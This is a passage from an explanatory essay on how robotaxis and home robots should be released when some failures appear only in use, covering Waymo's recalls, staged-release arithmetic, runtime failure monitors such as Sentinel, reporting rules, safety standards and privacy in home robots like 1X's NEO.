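Outsiders have partly checked these claims. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the conclusion that the cars are safer than human drivers, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has also found that they crash less often. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling. Its accidents in Los Angeles still tripled in a year because it had more cars on the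 road. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do is strong for the kinds of driving they have done most, but much more limited for freeways, where passenger service began only in November 2025.

These statistics also barely reflect the failures behind the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 freeway incidents of October and November or from the school-bus defect, so all of those events count as successful driving in a safety record based on crashes.

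That is a problem when the failure is rare but could be deadly. At half a million trips a week, the 11 incidents correspond to about one in 260,000 trips, or one in 26,000 freeway trips if one trip in ten used a freeway. None of the 11 ended in a collision, but that is weak evidence that such incidents rarely cause one. Even if the incidents were independent, the chance that one ends in a collision could be as high as 24 percent.

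Suppose that one incursion in 50 would kill a construction worker. At the rate seen in October and November, the fleet would have about 100 incursions a year, which would cause about two deaths. At 2 million miles a week, it would drive about 100 million miles in that year. Crashes would kill about one person over the same distance at the human death rate that RAND used. This kind of failure alone could therefore make the fleet deadlier than human drivers, even though 11 incursions would most likely pass without a death. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and the fleet probably drives more than 2 million miles a week now, so this is not an estimate of the danger. But it shows why a regulator might ban a company with excellent crash statistics from driving on freeways.

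A fair judgment would also consider how often people do the same things. Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, and some drive into closed lanes. Waymo wrote that its safety board considered the rate at which people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include that rate.

### Robots without recall reports

The Roomba's trouble with pet waste was as foreseeable as Waymo's with construction zones, and it was also discovered in use. But the public evidence is mostly stories that customers chose to share. One owner reported five to ten accidents in two years. If that robot ran every day, it spread the mess about once every 70 to 150 runs. That rate covers only one household with one dog. Estimating the rate for all Roombas would require counts of accidents and runs across many homes, including those where owners didn't report the accidents.

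iRobot's remedy was also slower to reach customers than Waymo's. A robotaxi company can update its fleet within weeks, whereas the Roomba's solution came only with a later model. Owners of the older robots had to keep checking the floor before each run or buy a new machine.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* gives the clearest count of unplanned failures outside driving among the robots described earlier. Its 30 equipment faults amount to at least one for every 22 hours that a robot worked. The count is valuable because it can be set against how long the robots worked, whereas Nomagic does not say how many attempts produced its millions of edge cases. However, the count comes from a research project, not from customers' premises.

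If a household robot shuts a cat in a cupboard, there may be no public record of it unless the owner complains to someone who publishes the story. Without one, other developers cannot add the situation to their tests. Buyers cannot calculate how often it happens either, because they have neither the number of incidents nor the number of hours the robots have operated.

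## How robots should be released if some failures appear only in use

If some failures appear only in use, a robot's first customers and the people around them help discover those failures, whether they want to or not. The usual way to limit this risk is to release robots in stages, starting with a few in restricted conditions and adding more as the evidence builds up.

Releasing software in stages reduces how often a failure recurs before developers fix it, though it doesn't reduce the exposure needed to find the failure. Waymo's fleet received 12 citations, about one per 1.2 million miles, before the company had corrected the school-bus defect in every car. If only a tenth of the cars had received the faulty release, they would have received about one citation in the same period. But discovery would have been slower, because those cars would have driven 200,000 miles a week and taken six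 weeks on average to receive the first citation.

Delaying a robot's release can also lead to deaths if the robot is safer than what it replaces. Vehicle collisions kill around 40,000 Americans a year, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). If driverless cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers, releasing them sooner would prevent some of those deaths. The argument against delay is much weaker for a robot that folds towels, because folding towels by hand is already safe.

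### People who never agreed

Critics object that robotaxi companies are experimenting on a public that has not consented. Although passengers choose to ride, a construction worker behind a row of cones or a child getting off a school bus doesn't choose to be exposed to the risk.

Requiring individual consent would give every pedestrian a veto over every new vehicle. Nobody asks pedestrians for permission before a 16-year-old learns to drive. Elected legislatures set the conditions, and the police enforce them. Robots can be released without individual consent on the same basis, but only if public authorities know what the robots are doing and can restrict them.

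Authorities can also disagree about who speaks for the public. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority, acting on residents' behalf, asked the California Public Utilities Commission to reject Waymo's request for commercial service throughout the city. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that blocked traffic. Such decisions belonged to the state, and in August the commission allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to operate commercially around the clock. Within days, Cruise's cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire truck.

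Bystanders also benefit if the cars make the streets safer, but at the start of a release nobody knows whether they will. An average benefit also doesn't help the person who is injured, so the company should at least have to compensate that person without a long dispute over fault.

Polls suggest that many people object to the lack of rules more than to the robots. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61 percent said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. A survey by the University of California, Berkeley, found that 72.5 percent of people who ride in San Francisco's driverless cars trust their safety, compared with 51 percent of pedestrians and cyclists. Riding in the cars may build trust, or people who distrust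 the cars may avoid riding in them.

### Narrow limits and human help

The most direct protection is to limit the robot to a narrow operational design domain. 1X plans to block its NEO robot from cooking at first, SMARTmania reports. This prevents the robot from causing a stove fire, even if its training data included no pans of hot oil.

Safe limits for a robot that follows spoken instructions need to cover more than place, weather and speed. In *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, Ando, who works at Panasonic's research center in Singapore, proposes a "site envelope" that also includes working routines, network quality and what the robot's model can tell apart. A hospital delivery robot might be inside its mapped area but outside its envelope because the elevators are overloaded. A robot arm might be able to grip an object but not recognize that it is prohibited. Ando wants robots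 to detect when they leave the envelope and then hand control to a person or move to a safe state.

The limits of the robot's understanding are probably the hardest to monitor. A robot can measure its network delay, but if it mistakes a bottle of bleach for a bottle of water, it has no obvious signal that it needs help.

Narrow limits also slow learning, because they keep the robot away from new situations. Developers eventually have to widen them, and it helps to change one condition at a time. If a company adds stairs, pets and cooking in the same week and accidents rise, it can't tell from the increase alone which addition caused it.

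A robot may be able to work in less restricted conditions if people supervise it. A person on site can grab the robot or press a stop button, but employing that person costs as much as having someone do the job by hand. Remote staff are cheaper because each can supervise several robots. California distinguishes between remote drivers, who steer a car in real time, and remote assistants, who provide guidance while the car continues to drive itself.

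As Koopman warned, remote help fails when many robots need it at once. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help per hour. One assistant can look after 20 robots with 20 minutes an hour to spare. If a power outage stops all 20 together, the last one waits 38 minutes for help. Something similar happened in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a blackout turned off traffic signals. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

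A remote supervisor is also too slow to prevent many household accidents. A glass takes less than half a second to fall from a kitchen counter to the floor. Remote help works best when a robot has stopped and asked for it, and is of little use when the robot does the wrong thing without detecting the error.

### Detecting a failure as it happens

Software can watch a robot more closely than a remote assistant who oversees 20 robots. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes a monitor called Sentinel. Developers give it a description of the task and recordings of successful runs. It needs no examples of failure, so it can in principle detect failures that nobody has anticipated.

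Part of Sentinel checks for erratic behavior by comparing a robot's successive plans. The policies it monitors plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the next. When the robot is working well, the overlapping parts agree. If one plan goes to the left of a vase and the next goes to the right, the robot may hit the vase.

Either side may be a reasonable choice, so comparing one plan with the next could produce a false alarm. Sentinel instead samples many possible plans at each step and measures how much the whole distribution has changed. It adds up these changes over the run:

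$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\left(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of movements the robot carries out before it replans, and *j* is the number of times it has replanned by time *t*. The two π terms are the old and new distributions for the movements that both plans cover, and D̂ is the distance between them. Sentinel raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold, which Agia set so that about 95 percent of the successful recordings stayed below it.

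A robot can also fail without moving erratically, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. Sentinel therefore uses a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images, to judge from video of the run whether the robot is making enough progress. GPT-4o, the model used in most of the tests, took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is fast enough for a robot that has stalled but too slow for one that is about to hit something.

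In the physical test, a mobile robot had to push a chair from starting positions that went beyond those in its demonstrations. Agia calibrated the monitor on 10 successful runs, then tested it on 10 successes and 10 failures. The check for erratic behavior detected 8 of the failures and the video check detected 9. Together they detected all 10, after an average of 9.6 seconds, and raised one false alarm.

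A monitor shouldn't sound an alarm whenever a scene looks unfamiliar, because the robot may still succeed. In simulated tests, two robots had to close a box whose size differed from those in their demonstrations, and they succeeded 41 percent of the time. Three monitors that compared the robots' observations with familiar ones raised an alarm in every successful run. Another monitor, Sentinel, raised an alarm in 10 percent of the successful runs and still detected all the failures.

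These results are encouraging, but 10 physical failures are very few. Even if the failures were independent, a monitor that detects only 74 percent of failures would have a 5 percent chance of detecting all 10. Agia also notes that Sentinel cannot guarantee detection and that it detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them, so the vase may already be on the floor when it raises an alarm.

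The larger weakness is that both checks are designed to detect a robot that is struggling. A robot that brings a knife to a toddler who asked for one would pass both if it moved consistently and made progress on its task. Waymo's cars probably looked just as competent when they drove past school buses. Agia acknowledges that erratic movement and lack of progress may not cover every kind of failure.

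False alarms also become a burden in a large fleet. Suppose 200 home robots each attempt 60 tasks a day, and 1 task in 1,000 fails. If the monitor detects every failure but also raises an alarm in 5 percent of successful runs, it will raise about 12 real alarms and 600 false ones a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes about 20 hours, which three people could manage. A fleet of 20,000 would need about 250 people. The company could raise the alarm threshold to save money, but the monitor would then miss some failures.

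### Reporting, stopping and updating

A monitor helps only the robot it runs on unless somebody records the failures it detects and acts on them. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report a driverless car's crash within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, an air bag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user is hit. Companies report most less serious crashes monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism".

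The order doesn't cover near misses, because NHTSA wanted to limit the work for companies. As a result, edge cases that don't cause a crash can go unreported. Waymo's 11 freeway incidents in October and November involved no collision, so they did not require crash reports. They became public partly through a recall report, but a company has to file one only once it has found a defect, so it doesn't give the early warning that a report of the first near miss would have.

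Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. If a robot has 100 near misses for every serious injury, developers can notice a worsening trend long before there are enough injuries to reveal it. They have to check that the ratio still holds, though, because a software change could prevent harmless bumps without preventing any injuries.

California's 2026 rules require companies to report more information. They must report how far their cars drive, system failures, and immobilizations, in which a stopped car can't continue and someone has to drive it away. During testing, they must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or higher. Hard braking means slowing at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and losing at least 3 meters per second of speed in total.

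A car that drives quickly through a row of cones may trigger none of these reports. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, but the notice carries no fine. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, Koopman says that even a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company", and that keeping score might be enough motivation. He thinks the important thing is what happens after a notice is issued, but the rules don't make clear what the DMV will do with one.

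The people who receive the reports also need the power to restrict a fleet without shutting it down. When Cruise's cars caused trouble in August 2023, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50 percent cut in the fleet. On October 2, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew the permit after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the incident before the dragging began, and Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver.

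Under the new rules, the DMV can reduce the size of a fleet, restrict its hours, roads or weather, or require a person on board. The DMV imposed such a restriction in November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways but not from other roads. A regulator is more likely to act early if it doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and closing a business. But the Cruise case shows how much a regulator depends on evidence that the company controls.

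Companies should write their own stopping rules before a release, because after an accident it is tempting to decide that the circumstances were too unusual to count. A maker of home robots might decide to stop the whole fleet after any injury requiring medical treatment, and to stop selling new robots after three falls near a person in one week.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A stalled robotaxi may block an ambulance, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. A stop command for a humanoid should therefore make it sit or kneel before its motors switch off, unless moving would cause more harm than a fall.

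After fixing a failure, the developers have to test again for other failures as well as the original one. Ando recommends checking that any new model, instruction, map or safety monitor preserves the robot's competence, timing and safety, and that the developers can return to the old version. They also have to recalibrate the monitor. Sentinel's threshold comes from successful runs of a particular policy, so a retrained policy that moves differently could cause many false alarms or make real failures harder to detect. The update should then go to a small part of the fleet first, for the same reason as the original release.

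### Two hundred robots for a month

Suppose a company lends 200 robots to families, who use each one for 6 hours a day for 30 days, a total of 36,000 hours. If no robot seriously injures anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one serious injury per 12,000 hours.

The company wants to show that the rate of serious injuries is below one per million hours. This takes 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury, or 2,500 days with 200 robots. It could get there in 25 days by releasing 20,000 robots at once. But they would operate for 120,000 hours a day, so at the upper bound they would seriously injure 10 people a day. If diagnosing and fixing the problem took a month, they would seriously injure 300 people in that time.

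The true rate is probably lower than the upper bound, but the company can still use the bound to decide how many robots to add. If the fleet has operated for *H* hours without a serious injury, and the next stage has *N* robots working *h* hours a day for *d* days, the expected number of serious injuries at the upper bound is

$$F=\frac{3}{H}\times N\,h\,d$$

If the company will accept no more than three in this worst case, the next stage can be as long as all the earlier ones together. With stages of 30 days, the release would look like this:

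| Stage | Robots | Total hours at the end | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 hours |
| 2 | 200 | 72,000 | 1 in 24,000 hours |
| 3 | 400 | 144,000 | 1 in 48,000 hours |
| 4 | 800 | 288,000 | 1 in 96,000 hours |
| 5 | 1,600 | 576,000 | 1 in 192,000 hours |
| 6 | 3,200 | 1,152,000 | 1 in 384,000 hours |
| 7 | 6,400 | 2,304,000 | 1 in 768,000 hours |
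| 8 | 12,800 | 4,608,000 | 1 in 1.5 million hours |

The fleet reaches 3 million hours after about seven months instead of seven years. The upper bound on injuries per hour halves whenever the fleet doubles, so in the worst case each new stage begins with about one serious injury every 10 days. The public should have as much say as the company in whether even that rate is acceptable. If the limit were one expected injury per stage instead of three, the pilot would justify only 12,000 more hours, or 10 more days with the same 200 robots.

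Even a good robot is unlikely to complete all these stages without seriously injuring someone. A robot that causes an average of one serious injury per million hours has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one in 3 million hours, so the company should plan for an injury. If there is exactly one, and the software stays the same, the company needs about 4.7 million hours to support the same claim. In practice the developers will change the software after an injury, and will then have to justify counting any hours from before the change.

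The number of homes matters as well as the number of hours. With only 200 homes in the pilot, as many as 1.5 percent of all homes could have some feature, such as an unusual staircase, that none of the pilot homes had. In a fleet of 20,000, that would affect up to 300 homes. If the company kept the same 200 robots in the same homes for 2,500 days, it would reach its 3 million hours but learn nothing about those staircases. Expanding gradually is therefore better than staying in the same homes for longer, provided that the company deliberately looks for different kinds of homes.

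### What current rules require

Developers of driverless vehicles can't list every hazard, and technical standards already account for this. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a broken component, such as when a camera misreads a scene. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and keep watching for new ones after release. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The company must also check in operation whether the argument's assumptions still hold. Neither standard is legally required in the United States.

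California requires developers of self-driving vehicles to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment. In each phase, cars need 50,000 miles of testing and heavy trucks need 500,000, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Developers must also submit a safety case. Robotaxi companies have to meet separate requirements from the Public Utilities Commission, as Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) notes.

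The mileage requirement can catch only gross defects. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are consistent with a rate as high as 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, about 32 times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers in RAND's study. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case, which is harder for outsiders to check than a mile count.

California set some of its requirements in response to failures that appeared in use. Companies must answer calls from emergency responders within 30 seconds. Local officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must avoid, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other responders. Some had driven into active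 emergency scenes or blocked ambulances.

NHTSA doesn't normally approve a car before it goes on sale, but it can set conditions when a company needs an exemption from existing standards. In July it allowed Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. The agency can let the cars do more as the technology matures, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). This is a staged release under federal supervision, but for only one company. A month earlier, NHTSA had withdrawn a proposal for AV STEP, a broader voluntary oversight program, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

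The agency also plans to test how driverless cars behave. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Stillman (*US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*) that he wants objective standards so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The White House budget office lists the rule as a request for public comment, so the tests are unlikely to start soon. They could cover school buses, construction zones and hand signals, which would be worthwhile given Waymo's record. But a fixed list contains only situations that people have already thought of, and developers will train for them. The plan also includes measures for tracking safety outcomes, which would be more useful for finding situations the list leaves out.

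From January 2027, the European Union's new Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to assess hazards that could arise as a machine's behavior changes, if those hazards are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale. It will also require an independent assessment of some safety functions based on self-evolving machine learning. The regulation leaves many household appliances to other EU laws, so its effect on home robots will depend on how authorities classify them.

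Humanoids don't yet have their own finished safety standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, an early version that national experts are still reviewing. Its developers aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

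Even once published, the draft standard for humanoids will cover only industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. The draft refers makers of household robots to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), also excludes consumer products. Humanoids in factories will therefore have a dedicated standard before humanoids that work around children do.

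### A robot with cameras in the living room

1X's NEO is among the first humanoids that ordinary families can order. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) reports that American customers should receive it at the end of 2026, for $20,000 or $499 a month. Customers elsewhere must wait until at least 2027. Børnich has described the first shipments as experimental, according to BGR.

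NEO is supposed to do familiar chores by itself. For unfamiliar ones, a 1X employee sees through the robot's cameras and controls it remotely with a virtual-reality headset. The employee can connect only if the owner agrees, and lights on the robot's head change color during the session.

This arrangement reduces the risk from unfamiliar tasks, but no employee is watching when the robot works alone, which is when its policy can make mistakes. Human control doesn't prevent every failure either. In an early test by journalists, NEO almost fell while closing a dishwasher, even though a person was controlling it the whole time.

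| | Robotaxi in California | Home robot such as NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Short encounters with many people on public roads | Many hours with the same few people |
| Severity | Can kill at ordinary driving speed | Usually less force, but access to stairs, water and sharp objects |
| Privacy | Cameras record mainly streets | Cameras and microphones record family life |
| Who sees failures | Company, regulators, police and passersby | Household and possibly the company |

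NEO, a soft-bodied home robot, weighs 30 kilograms. At a walking speed of 1 meter per second, it has about 1/12,000 of the kinetic energy of a two-ton car at 30 miles per hour. But many household dangers have little to do with speed. A slow robot can still leave a door open for a toddler or put bleach in the wrong cupboard.

The owner of a home robot accepts the terms when ordering it, but the owner's children, guests and cleaner haven't accepted anything. The company promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face doesn't hide letters left on a table, and that a robot barred from the bathroom can't clean it. Blurring could also make it harder for an operator to tell whether a child is about to grab the robot's hand.

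Supporters reply that people already let housekeepers and electricians into their homes. Unlike those workers, a robot may routinely record inside the home and send the recordings to a company, and a hacker could take control of it. China has proposed a mandatory standard for humanoids that would be stricter than a manufacturer's promise. It would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings and deadlines for deleting data, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026).

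Protecting privacy makes failures harder to discover. Børnich describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers share data from their homes so that the robot can improve. Sharing is optional, however, and 1X says NEO works without it. If a robot fails in the home of an owner who shares no data, the company may learn of it only if the owner complains. Families who refuse to share may also differ from those who agree, for example because they have small children, so the failures the company sees could be unrepresentative.

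The public will see even less. American manufacturers must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission of defects that could create a substantial hazard, but that rule doesn't require them to publish near misses or hours of use.

Much of the conflict between protecting privacy and learning from failures is avoidable, because measuring failures requires less data than fixing them. A robot could report its hours of operation, software version, falls, emergency stops and hard contacts without sending any pictures, and a regulator could make this a condition of sale. After a serious incident, the company could ask the household for the few minutes of video it needs to find the cause. A family might reasonably agree to that even if it would never let the company record continuously.
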